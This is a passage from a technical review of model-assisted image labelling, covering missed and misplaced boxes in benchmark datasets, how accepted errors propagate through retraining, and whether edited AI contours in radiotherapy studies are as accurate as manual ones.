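Penquitt and colleagues compared the old and new labels in four datasets. Missed objects were the most common error in all four when objects of any size counted, provided at least half of the annotators' votes agreed on the class. When only large, clear objects counted, meaning those at least 40 pixels high with 80% agreement, misplaced boxes were the most common error in KITTI, Pascal VOC and COCO.

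| Dataset | Missed, loose | Misplaced, loose | Wrong class, loose | Missed, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 | 2,685 | 3,497 | 98 |
| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 | 2,229 | 1,318 | 56 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 | 761 | 1,290 | 25 |

Cityscapes is the only dataset in which missed objects are still the most common error under the strict setting, because of how its training images were annotated. Annotators saw the original boxes on those images and only added what was missing, so they had little chance to reveal misplaced boxes. On the validation images, which they labelled from scratch, the strict count was 483 missed objects and 571 misplaced boxes.

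Under the loose setting, annotators who saw the old boxes found missed objects equal in number to 7.6% of the original labels, while those who started from scratch found 12.2%. Seeing the existing boxes may have made annotators search less thoroughly, but the two groups of images also differ.

The boundary between missed objects and misplaced boxes is partly arbitrary. An object counts as missed if its highest IoU with any original box is at most 0.1, and as misplaced if that IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. An unlabelled person standing partly behind a labelled one can therefore count as misplaced, which would understate the number of missed objects in crowds.

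Labelling conventions inflate the loose counts of missed objects. KITTI's creators marked some regions as "don't care" and labelled nothing inside them, and those regions contain 71% of KITTI's missed objects. COCO's annotators could put one box around a group of objects. The relabelling gave each object its own box, which raised the number of carrot labels from 371 to 2,039.

The COCO figures also don't quite agree. If 16,219 objects were missing and 36,781 were labelled, the miss rate would be about 31%, but the experts who searched the images estimated 13.1%. They counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels contain 10.3, so the experts probably ignored many small or crowded objects that the annotators had boxed.

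A miss rate therefore means little without a rule for which objects to label. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to box every visible object in the ImageNet images. The labels came to depend on how hard each person looked, so the researchers instead asked only for objects that stand out at first sight.

Under the loose setting, the table shows wrong classes in 0.1% to 2.6% of the original labels. This comparison can miss some class errors because it counts them only if the old and new boxes overlap closely. A separate expert check of the original labels found wrong classes in 1.4% to 3.9% of them, still well below the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet. A likely reason is that COCO has only 80 classes, most of them easy to tell apart, so reviewers are less often misled by a lookalike class.

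### Using a model to look for omissions

A model can find some of the objects that annotators missed and propose them for checking. In *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022), one pathologist first searched the images for dividing cells by hand. The team then trained a detector on those labels and used it to propose cells that the pathologist might have missed. The pathologist sorted these proposals, and the vast majority were not dividing cells. A second expert classified all the cells without seeing the earlier labels, and a third settled disagreements. A cell that both the first pathologist and the detector had missed would still have no label.

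Searching this way can take a lot of checking. Penquitt and colleagues tested what would happen if someone reviewed every detection that matched no original label, however low its confidence. On COCO, this would uncover 98% of the label errors, but only 2.1% of the detections would point to a real error, so the reviewer would check about 48 boxes for each error found. On Pascal VOC, the reviewer would check about 256. If the reviewer checked only COCO detections above the confidence threshold that best balanced precision and recall, 38% would point to a real error, but the review would find only 51% of the errors.

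### The detector sets a ceiling

If nobody searches for missed objects, the detector limits how good the labels can be. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation* (Klees, Heller and Rottmann, 2026) studied a method in which Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt, proposes the boxes. A person judges only a small share of them, and software applies each judgement to similar-looking boxes. No later step adds a box, so h is 0.

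The researchers simulated the annotator by matching proposals to the reference labels. Label quality on COCO approached an upper limit as the number of judgements grew. They calculated that limit by giving every correctly placed box exactly the right soft label, so better judgements could not have raised it. The limit arose mainly because the detector missed some objects and proposed boxes where there were none.

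Adding more detectors did not help:

| Source of the proposals, COCO | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 84.9% | 61.4% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World | 84.6% | 61.5% |
| Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT | 82.7% | 61.5% |

The three detectors apparently miss the same objects, at least when only proposals with a confidence of 0.5 or more are kept. With a lower cut-off, they would find more objects but also add false boxes. Object size also matters. In a related test, recall was 81% for large objects.

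If the detector finds 61.4% of the objects, a reviewer who wants labels on 90% has to add (0.90 − 0.614) / 0.386 = 74% of those it missed. The pathologists in the deletion experiment reached that rate only for the easiest cells, and their other rates ranged from 10% to 41%. More checking of existing boxes does not raise the share of missed objects that get labelled. Someone has to search the image for objects without a box, as annotators did in the separate completeness check for SAM 3.

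## What happens when accepted mistakes train the next model?

If the mistakes that annotators accept are scattered among mostly correct labels, the next model tends to learn the correct pattern and repeats few of them. If annotators accept the same mistake on most images of a certain kind, the next model learns it and proposes it again. Theory and some small experiments support this account, but hardly any study has followed errors through several rounds of labelling with real annotators.

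### Self-training without people

In self-training, a network learns from a few labelled images and then from its own unreviewed predictions, known as pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in the mistake and more resistant to change. This is *self-training confirmation bias*, which can occur without an annotator, unlike proposal bias.

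The researchers tested several versions of self-training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of validation images that the network got wrong.

| Training method | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images in each batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Blended images (mixup) | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both measures | 13.7% | 6.9% |

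The network trained on batches of 100 images. With 500 labelled images, a batch contained only about one real label, so the network learned almost entirely from its own predictions. Putting at least 16 labelled images in each batch meant that it always learned from some correct labels too. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network less confident in its predictions. Both measures made the network less confident in its wrong predictions.

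Networks trained on the labelled images alone had test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have increased the error with 500 labels and reduced it with 4,000, although the comparison is rough because the test images and some training details differed. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that the bias is worse with fewer labels, and that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training reduce it.

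The usual defence is to train only on confident predictions. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three well-known methods: FixMatch uses a fixed confidence cut-off, FlexMatch uses one for each class, and FreeMatch adjusts its cut-off during training. A cut-off removes doubtful predictions but lets confident mistakes through. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors applied to new kinds of images, explains how these mistakes can reinforce themselves. The model repeats its biased predictions in the next round, its confidence in them rises, and more predictions of the same kind pass the cut-off. Taking the labels from a running average of past models slows this drift but does not stop it, because the labels still come from the model's own predictions.

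### How many errors pass a human filter?

Annotators provide the outside check that self-training lacks. The number of errors they let through depends on three quantities:

- m, the share of proposals that are wrong
- a, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that annotators accept
- b, the false rejection rate, which is the share of right proposals that annotators reject.

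Of all proposals, a share m × a is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − m) × (1 − b) is right and accepted. The share of errors among the accepted labels is therefore:

e = ma / (ma + (1 − m)(1 − b))

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 labels, of which 30% are wrong (m = 0.30). Annotators accept 20% of the wrong labels (a = 0.20) and reject 5% of the right ones (b = 0.05). They therefore accept 60 wrong labels and 665 right ones, so the error rate among the 725 accepted labels (e) is about 8%.

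| Situation | m | a | b | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Better model, same annotators | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Better model, more trusting annotators | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| Rare subgroup that the model usually gets wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 88% |

If growing trust raises a from 0.20 to 0.50, the project loses about half the benefit of the better model. Trust may or may not grow this way, since early accuracy made no meaningful difference in the short experiment by Beck and colleagues.

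The false acceptance rate of 0.80 for the rare subgroup is realistic when the errors are convincing, because the pathologists who reviewed planted mistakes left a similar share of the fake cells in place.

The overall error share can be low even when a subgroup like this has a high one. If the subgroup makes up 2% of all proposals and the other 98% have the values in the second row, the overall error share is only 3.9%, but the subgroup accounts for 42% of the errors. A random sample of the accepted labels would be about 96% correct and would include few images from the subgroup.

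The experiment in *We don't need no bounding-boxes* allows a rough estimate of these quantities for real annotators. If its published error rates are shares of the yes and no answers, about 65% of the boxes shown were wrong, and annotators accepted about 8% of the wrong boxes and rejected about 16% of the right ones. Despite the low false acceptance rate, e, the share of accepted boxes that were wrong, was 15% because the model proposed so many wrong boxes. Most of these errors were borderline and did the detector little harm.

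The formula leaves out missed objects. Training often treats unlabelled areas as background, so the next detector can learn from a missed object to ignore similar ones. In the 2016 procedure, for example, a second dog in a picture could enter the training set as background.

### Why some errors fade and others persist

A model learns from many similar images at once. Suppose 8% of the vans in a dataset are mislabelled, some as "car", some as "bus" and some as "truck". Most vans are still labelled "van", so the next model learns the right class and proposes fewer wrong labels for annotators to accept. But if 88% of the accepted labels for one unusual type of van are "truck", the next model learns that these vans are trucks. Annotators then see the same wrong proposal in every round.

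The tipping point is where half of the accepted labels for a kind of image are wrong. Setting e to 1/2 in the formula gives the share of wrong proposals at which this happens:

m* = 1 / (1 + a / (1 − b))

With b = 0.05, the tipping point m* is 83% if annotators accept 20% of wrong proposals, 66% if they accept 50%, and 54% if they accept 80%. The rare subgroup, with 90% of its proposals wrong, is past the tipping point in all three cases.

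In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues derived the same threshold for models trained on machine-made labels that a verifier has filtered. They proved that, with two equally common classes, simple classifiers and unlimited data, the trained model is perfectly accurate below the threshold and gets everything wrong above it. The accuracy of real models changes less abruptly. With more than two classes, the wrong labels may be split between several classes, so the right class can still be the most common with less than half of the labels.

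The proof also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong label, but annotators accept plausible errors more often than absurd ones. The threshold is therefore more informative when applied to one kind of image at a time than to a whole dataset, where some kinds of image can exceed the threshold even if the average is low.

In simulations with limited data and a fairly weak verifier, the model performed best when trained on about 10,000 accepted examples and got worse with more. This may be because extra data averages out scattered errors but not the verifier's consistent ones.

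*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) gives some direct evidence that retraining reduces the effect of scattered errors. It includes a test on CIFAR-100N, a set of small photographs in 100 classes whose labels contain real annotators' mistakes. A network trained on these labels reached 55.5% accuracy. Retraining on the network's own predictions raised this to 56.9%, and retraining only on the predictions that matched the annotators' labels raised it to 57.7%. Self-training helped here, perhaps because every image started with a human label.

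However, scattered errors can do harm by amplifying a consistent error. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. They then trained a network on these answers, and on two artificial sets of labels with the same bias.

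| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of network | Tilt of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 66% | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight excess of "sad" | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people, but its bias toward "sad" was five times as large. When trained on random labels, it classified every set as sad. If the labels contain little information about an image, the best guess is the more common answer, so a model can learn to always give an answer that is only slightly more common in the labels. This suggests that in an image dataset, consistent errors are most likely to grow in ambiguous classes, where annotators also disagree most.

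### Hard cases drop out of the training set

If a project trains only on accepted labels and discards rejected images, it loses many of its hard images. Suppose 800 images are easy and 200 are hard. The model labels 90% of the easy images and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and annotators have the same error rates as before (a = 0.20, b = 0.05).

| Images | Number | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Share accepted |
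|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 684 | 16 | 88% |
| Hard | 200 | 57 | 28 | 43% |

Hard images make up 20% of the collection but only 11% of the accepted labels, and a third of their accepted labels are wrong. The next model therefore gets only 57 correctly labelled hard images out of a possible 200. It may improve on the easy images but hardly at all on the hard ones, which would then be left out of the accepted labels again in the next round.

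*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski, 2026) reports this kind of selection in photographs of clouds, where the model's own confidence, rather than a person, determined which labels were accepted. The accepted labels were 94.6% to 97.7% accurate but came disproportionately from the easier types of sky. Adding them to the training set brought no large or consistent improvement over training on the labelled images alone.

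However, the cloud experiment left little room for improvement, since accuracy rose only from 63.5% with 1% of the training labels to 73.5% with all of them. Asking for labels on the most uncertain images, which often showed mixed or easily confused clouds, also brought only modest gains. The researchers kept most of the network fixed during training, which may have limited what it could learn from hard examples.

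Correcting rejected proposals instead of discarding them keeps hard images in the training set. Searching the image again after each rejection, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did, can also keep these images in the set. Neither approach fixes a wrong label that was accepted, because the loop does not return to accepted images.

### Models that repeat labels they have memorised

A team may want to use its latest model to check labels from earlier rounds. If the model was trained on those labels, it may simply repeat them. An annotator who sees the same label again could take this for confirmation, although the repeated label is not new evidence.

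*We don't need no bounding-boxes* used its ten-part initial search to guard against the same problem. A classifier that uses many measurements of each image can easily separate almost any set of boxes from the background, including wrong ones, so it gives high scores to the boxes it was trained on.

*Cross-fold proposals* are labels proposed by models trained on other parts of the dataset, or folds. With five folds, for example, the developers train five models, each on four folds, and use each model to propose labels only for the fold left out of its training. If one van is accidentally labelled "truck", a model trained on the other folds will probably propose "van", and annotators can use the disagreement to find the image and check it again.

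In *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network*, doctors corrected labels for images of bone marrow cells over five rounds of review, combined with fivefold cross-validation. In each round, they looked at the images where the network's prediction differed from the label, decided which was right and corrected the label if it was wrong. Some of the mistakes were the doctors' own. Each review took several minutes, while tuning the network could take days.

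Cross-fold proposals cannot reveal an error that occurs in every fold. If annotators have labelled all vans of one type as trucks, every model learns the same mistake and its predictions match the wrong labels. Near-identical images cause a similar problem when they are split across folds, because a model may have trained on the next frame of the same video. Keeping related images in one fold prevents this.

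A second model from a different source may not share the first one's mistakes. Volkov and colleagues used different models for the proposals when their annotators reviewed their earlier ImageNet labels. The second pass also let the annotators apply the final guidelines, which the team had still been developing during the first.

### Theory of repeated retraining

Two theories describe what happens when models train on model-made labels over many rounds. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose predictions go into the next training set without review. In each round, the dataset gains H new labels from people and K from the current model. Let δ be the largest amount by which a model's predictions are more biased than its training data. The total increase in bias is then never more than:

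((H + K) / H) × δ

If 80% of the new labels come from the model, the limit is 5δ. If half do, it is 2δ. The researchers tested this in two image experiments:

| Experiment | Share of new labels from the model | Biased prediction | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, half of them dogs, 90 rounds | 80% | "Dog" | About 50% | 0.8 points higher |
| Same photographs, 90 rounds | 50% | "Dog" | About 50% | 0.3 points higher |
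| People in activities labelled mostly female, 16 rounds | 80% | "Female" | 90% | 97% |
| Same activities, 16 rounds | 50% | "Female" | 90% | 95% |

In the dog experiment, the bias hardly grew, and overall accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points because the dataset became ten times larger. In the second experiment, the original labels were 70% female, and the first model had already raised that share by 20 points before any feedback. Sixteen rounds of feedback added another 5 to 7 points. Because δ is 20 points here, even the smaller limit of 2δ would allow the share to reach 110%, so the theory gives no useful guarantee.

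Whether accepted mistakes skew the next dataset depends on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. Suppose pictures of female health workers do not show whether each person is a nurse or a doctor, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always predicts the most likely label will call all of them nurses, which increases the share of "nurse" labels in the next dataset. If the model instead predicts "nurse" two-thirds of the time, the proportion will stay the same but many individuals will still be mislabelled, so a stable proportion does not show whether individual errors disappear.

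In assisted labelling, annotators review the model's labels, which should make the loop safer than the theory predicts. But the theory assumes there are new human labels that the model has not influenced. If annotators see a proposal on every image, there are no such labels, so H is 0 and the formula sets no limit. Any protection then depends on the annotators' willingness to reject and correct the model's proposals.

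In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a theoretical process in which a model generates data, a person or another model accepts or rejects each example, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. They proved that, for a simple statistical model (linear regression), the trained model approaches the verifier's estimate of the truth as the amount of accepted data grows. At first, filtering helps by removing random error, but the verifier's bias determines the final result. A stricter verifier with the same bias gets the model to that result sooner but does not change it.

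By analogy, suppose annotators consistently prefer boxes that extend 3 pixels too far. A detector whose boxes extend 10 pixels too far would improve with each round until the error fell to 3 pixels, but one that started with an error of 1 pixel would get worse.

An experiment with handwritten digits matched the theory's main prediction. The first image generator trained on 500 real digits, and each later one on the 10% of generated digits that a verifier rated as most realistic. The images improved quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds, their FID (a measure of distance from real images) was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or worse images. The verifier also rejected unusual digits disproportionately often, so this loop lost hard cases too.

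Image labelling differs from the setup Yi and colleagues study because the images are real and annotators can correct a label instead of only rejecting it. However, Yi and colleagues assume that the verifier's judgement stays fixed. Proposal bias moves the annotator's judgement towards the model, so the loop may have no fixed standard to converge to.

### Experiments with real annotators

The closest test of that last possibility is the second half of Glickman and Sharot's face experiment. Fifty new people first judged sets of faces on their own and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more sets, answering once before and once after seeing the biased network's answer. They changed their answer on about a third of the sets where the network disagreed. Their first answers also shifted, from 51% sad in the first block to 61% in the last, so people had learned the network's bias and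 were applying it before they saw its answer.

When people in a similar experiment saw other people's answers instead of a model's, the bias did not grow. The faces were on screen for only half a second, however. The experiment with the model covers the path from people to model and back to people, but the researchers did not train a second network on the new answers.

The 2016 verification experiment has the clearest design among labelling projects because real annotators reviewed boxes between rounds of retraining. It reports the quality of the final boxes and of the detector, but not how often a falsely accepted box led to similar errors in other images.

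Several medical and biological projects have run multi-round loops with experts:

- *Subcutaneous edema segmentation on abdominal CT using multi-class labels and iterative annotation* describes a model that marks fluid under the skin. The first version, trained on ten patients, wrongly marked some breast tissue. Experts corrected only part of each scan, because the fluid was too diffuse to correct everywhere, but in the published example these errors shrank considerably after retraining.
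- In *Automated segmentation of neurons and spinal cord structures in immunofluorescence images*, researchers refined outlines of neurons over seven rounds. They looked for areas where the network made systematic errors and chose new training samples from them, and the outlines improved steadily.
- For *A Pre-Trained Model Customization Framework for Accelerated PET/MR Segmentation of Abdominal Fat*, experts corrected a model's masks as the training set grew from 59 scans to 157 and then 328. An independent expert outlined ten scans by hand, and the team compared all three versions of the model with those outlines.

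The first two projects suggest that consistent errors can shrink if experts notice and correct them. They provide little evidence about errors that experts accept. An independent reference, as in the third project, can show whether the model is drifting away from manual labels, but ten scans may include few examples of a rare error.

Other work focuses on speed or on a single round. *LOST* (2019) measured the time per box as two annotators labelled batches of 150 images with a detector retrained after each batch. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested a display that directs reviewers to uncertain boxes. It suggests that better labels and better uncertainty estimates could reinforce each other over repeated retraining, but warns that reviewers may stop checking boxes that the display does not flag.

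Nobody appears to have run an experiment that tests the whole account. Researchers would need to plant both scattered and consistent errors in the first model's proposals, then have one group of annotators review them while another labels the same images by hand. They would then retrain a separate model on each group's labels for several rounds. Comparing the results with independent reference labels would show how many of the planted errors survived and whether the models had spread them to new images.

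## Are assisted labels as good as labels made by hand?

Assisted labels can be as good as manual ones, or slightly better, if the model's proposals are close to correct and the object has a clear outline. If the proposals are poor and the outline is hard to see, assisted labels can be worse, even when experienced doctors edit them. Annotators who start from the same proposal nearly always agree with each other more than those who label by hand, but they may be agreeing on the model's mistake.

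### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose several annotators outline the same organ. At any point on the outline, each person's error consists of a part b that everyone shares and a personal part that differs between annotators. The personal parts average out to zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is s. The average squared distance from the true outline is then:

mean squared error = b² + s²

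Comparing two annotators cancels the part they share, so their disagreement depends on s alone:

mean squared disagreement = 2s²

The table compares manual outlines that have no shared error with assisted outlines that are more consistent but all err in the same direction. The last two columns are root mean squares.

| Method | Shared error b | Personal spread s | Mean squared error | Typical error | Typical disagreement |
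|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 mm | 3 mm | 9 mm² | 3.0 mm | 4.2 mm |
| Assisted | 3.5 mm | 1 mm | 13.25 mm² | 3.6 mm | 1.4 mm |

Assistance cuts the disagreement by two-thirds but makes the typical error about a fifth larger. Adding annotators widens this gap in error, because averaging reduces the errors particular to each annotator but not the ones they share. The average of three manual outlines would have a typical error of 1.7 mm, compared with 3.5 mm for the average of three assisted ones.

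Partial editing can produce a shared error of this size. Suppose the proposal lies 5.25 mm outside the true edge, and each annotator moves it a third of the way towards the line they would have drawn by hand. Two-thirds of the proposal's error remains, which is 3.5 mm, but only a third of the 3 mm personal spread, which is 1 mm. With the same editing habit, assisted outlines are more accurate than manual ones as long as the proposal is off by less than 4.2 mm, so a proposal can improve the labels even if it is somewhat less accurate than a typical manual outline.

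The formulas can also be used to check whether the error in real data is mostly personal or mostly shared. If annotators' labels are further from each other than from a reference, 2s² is larger than b² + s², so s is larger than b and most of the error is personal. If the labels are closer to each other, most of the error is shared. The check needs a good reference, because any mistake in it looks like an error that all the annotators share.

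### Prostate contours: more agreement, less accuracy

The clearest real example comes from radiotherapy, where doctors outline the organ to treat and the nearby organs to spare. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two radiation oncologists with more than ten years' experience outlined the prostate, rectum, bladder and femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones) on CT scans of 15 patients. Two months later, they edited outlines that a commercial program had drawn for the same patients.

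The oncologists did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, without seeing their earlier contours. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers told the oncologists there were 30 patients. After all the contouring, a panel of one radiologist and two prostate oncologists agreed on a reference contour for each structure.

Agreement between the two oncologists rose for every structure:

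| Structure | Dice, both by hand | Dice, both editing AI contours |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate (the treatment target) | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Rectum | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Bladder | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Right femoral head | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Left femoral head | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Each oncologist's labels also became more consistent between sessions. For the prostate, the Dice score between an oncologist's two attempts rose from 0.86 to 0.90 for the first and from 0.83 to 0.92 for the second.

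The researchers added ten more patients, making 25, for the comparison with the panel's contours. The table gives the Dice score of each set of contours against the panel's.

| Structure | AI alone | First oncologist, manual | First oncologist, edited | Second oncologist, manual | Second oncologist, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
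| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

For the prostate, both oncologists' edited contours were further from the panel's than their manual ones. Their edits improved the AI's contours, but closed only about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's score and their manual scores. For the bladder and femoral heads, where the AI's contours were already good, the edited contours were about as accurate as the manual ones or slightly better.

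The prostate scores are consistent with shared errors. The contours the oncologists drew by hand overlapped less with each other (0.78) than with the panel's (0.83 and 0.85), so most of the error differed between oncologists. After editing, most of the error was shared, since their contours overlapped more with each other (0.89) than with the panel's (0.80 and 0.81).

Arjmandi and colleagues offer two explanations. The oncologists may have trusted the AI's contours too much and changed them too little, which is known as automation bias. Or they may have judged the contours good enough for treatment and chosen not to spend time on small differences. The study did not record their reasons or editing times, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

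The researchers also calculated radiation doses for nine patients per oncologist. Using treatment plans designed for the panel's contours, they measured the dose that at least 95% of the target (the prostate plus a safety margin) would receive if another contour were the true one. This dose averaged 70 Gy for the panel's own contours, 46 and 57 Gy for the two oncologists' manual contours, and 59 and 67 Gy for their edited ones. The edited contours did better on this measure despite their lower Dice scores.

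The edited contours had the better dose figure because they were consistently too small in the middle of the prostate, where the manual ones tended to be too large. A small contour fits more easily inside the irradiated area, so the better figure does not mean that the edited contours were more accurate. The manual contours' tendency to be too large shows that they can share an error too.

The researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, and all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. This is some evidence that the contours were good enough. But they seem to have scored each plan on the contours it was made for. If so, the result does not show that the dose would cover the prostate as the panel drew it.

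The study is also limited to two oncologists, one hospital and one program. The manual work always came first, so any practice effect should have favoured the edited contours, but other changes over the two months could have favoured either method. Sporring notes the same weakness in a comparison where two radiologists outlined ten adrenal tumours by hand and then, a week later, with assistance.

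The differences for the prostate were only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.030 and 0.045), and the researchers applied the usual 5% threshold to each of 20 such comparisons. They also do not say whether the two oncologists on the panel were the ones who took part. If they were, the reference would probably favour their manual contours.

Some of the distance measurements look doubtful too. For one femoral head, the edited contours had a Dice score of 0.93, yet 95% of the outline was supposedly within 0.2 mm of the panel's, even though the scans had pixels almost 1 mm wide. The Dice scores are probably more reliable.

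### Livers, lung tumours and cell nuclei

Assistance did better in a study of livers, where the model was about as accurate as people. In *Reducing inter-observer variability and interaction time of MR liver volumetry* (Chlebus, Meine and colleagues, 2019), three clinicians outlined 21 livers on MRI scans by hand, and two other people corrected a neural network's outlines of the same livers. The researchers compared all of these with more careful reference outlines.

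| Outlines | Dice | Error in liver volume |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, three people | 0.94 to 0.95 | 3.6% to 5.8% |
| Network alone | 0.95 | 4.5% |
| Corrected, two people | 0.95 to 0.96 | 3.1% to 3.5% |

The average difference between people's volume errors fell from 2.75 percentage points when they labelled by hand to 0.69 when they corrected the model's predictions. This measure ignores whether an error is too large or too small, so two people would count as agreeing perfectly if one made the liver 5% too large and the other made it 5% too small. It may therefore understate the disagreement in both groups.

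Much of the gain in accuracy came from one patient with a large tumour. All three clinicians who worked by hand left the tumour out of the liver, which made their volumes about 22% too small. The reference included it, as did both corrected outlines. Starting from the network's proposal prevented the error. Across all patients, the average volume error was 4.7% by hand and 3.3% after correction. Without this patient, it was 3.8% and 3.5%. Chlebus and colleagues suggest that proposals can help people follow the guidelines behind the training data.

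The design leaves some doubt about how much the corrections improved the outlines. The people who corrected the network's outlines were not the people who drew outlines by hand, so differences in skill may explain part of the difference in the results. One of the two correctors had also drawn reference outlines, and only that person's corrected outlines were significantly more accurate than the network's own.

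In *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* (Trimpl, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), the same nine clinicians outlined ten tumours by hand and with an assisted tool, at least a week apart. To balance the order, they started half the cases by hand and half with the tool. With the tool, a clinician outlined the tumour on one or more slices of the scan, and the model extended the outline to the other slices.

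The average Dice score between each clinician's outline and the group's consensus was 0.73 by hand and 0.77 with the tool. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the ten tumours. However, the tool reduced the spread at the places where clinicians disagreed most, a local improvement that the overall score did not reflect.

This study cannot measure accuracy directly, because the consensus came from the clinicians' own outlines, but it can give some evidence about shared error. Combining nine outlines removes much of the personal error, so a large shift between the manual consensus and the assisted one would suggest that the tool had moved everyone's outlines in the same direction. In the two cases that Trimpl and colleagues illustrate, the shift was no more than 3 mm, whereas individual outlines of most tumours varied by about 10 mm either way. One likely reason for the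 small shift is that the model extended each clinician's own outline, so the clinicians did not all start from the same proposal.

For *Dataset of segmented nuclei in Hematoxylin and Eosin stained histopathology images* (Hou, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), three graduate students corrected the cell nuclei labels produced by Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network, on 1,356 small patches of tissue images. Each student also labelled the same 27 patches from scratch. The students' labels from scratch agreed slightly better with the corrected labels (Dice score of 0.78 to 0.80) than with one another (0.75 to 0.77).

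The study had no independent reference for these patches, but the error formulas still allow a rough conclusion. Let b be the shared error of the corrected labels and s′ their personal spread. The mean squared difference between two manual labels is 2s², and between a manual and a corrected label it is s² + s′² + b². The manual-to-corrected difference is smaller exactly when:

b² + s′² < s²

The left side is the mean squared error of the corrected labels, and the right side is the mean squared error of the manual labels. By this reasoning, the corrected labels were slightly more accurate, but this assumes that the manual labels had no shared error and that errors in the two sets were unrelated. The same three students made both sets, so their habits may have made the sets more similar.

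### What 25 contouring studies measured

The largest body of evidence is about agreement between clinicians. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours, 18 of them with deep-learning programs. In nearly all the studies, clinicians agreed more than when they contoured by hand. Agreement improved most consistently for organs with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and heart. Some disagreement remained in every study, and some studies found little benefit for lymph nodes in the breast and pelvis.

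Darby and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. Of the 25 studies in the review, only the prostate study by Arjmandi and colleagues explicitly assessed automation bias. The review therefore gives good evidence that editing the same proposals makes contours more alike, but little evidence about whether they are better.

Some of the gains in agreement are so large that the model's proposal probably accounts for much of them. In one small study, Dice between clinicians rose from 0.52 to 0.94 for the sigmoid colon, the last bend of the bowel before the rectum. Some of the original disagreement may have been about where the sigmoid colon starts and ends. Clinicians who start from the same proposal can end up using the same boundary, which is useful if the boundary is a matter of convention but harmful if the model puts it in the wrong place.

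The studies also vary in quality. Six had only two observers, and the reviewers had some concern about bias in the design or reporting of 13. In five, observers saw the same scans again after a month or less and may have remembered their first contours. The studies used such different measures that the reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate.

### Models trained on assisted labels

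A model trained on many images averages out scattered errors but learns consistent ones, so it matters whether the errors in its labels differ between annotators or are shared. In the example at the start of this section, a model trained on a large set of manual outlines would learn the true edge, while one trained on as many assisted outlines would learn an edge 3.5 mm too far out. If the proposals were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, more of their error would average out.

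Comparing models trained on the same number of images shows whether an assisted label is as useful as a manual one, but the better method for a project is the one that gives the better model for the same labelling time. The two comparisons can favour different methods. In the 2016 verification experiment, drawn boxes gave the better detector when both methods covered all the images, but verified boxes did better when both had the same annotation time.

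*A YOLO-Based Semi-Automated Labeling Approach to Improve Fault Detection Efficiency* (2025), a study of railway videos, gives a small comparison at equal numbers of images:

| Training images | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| 100 manual and 100 assisted | 0.84 |
| 100 manual and 200 assisted | 0.86 |
| 100 manual and 300 assisted | 0.87 |
| 400 manual | 0.89 |

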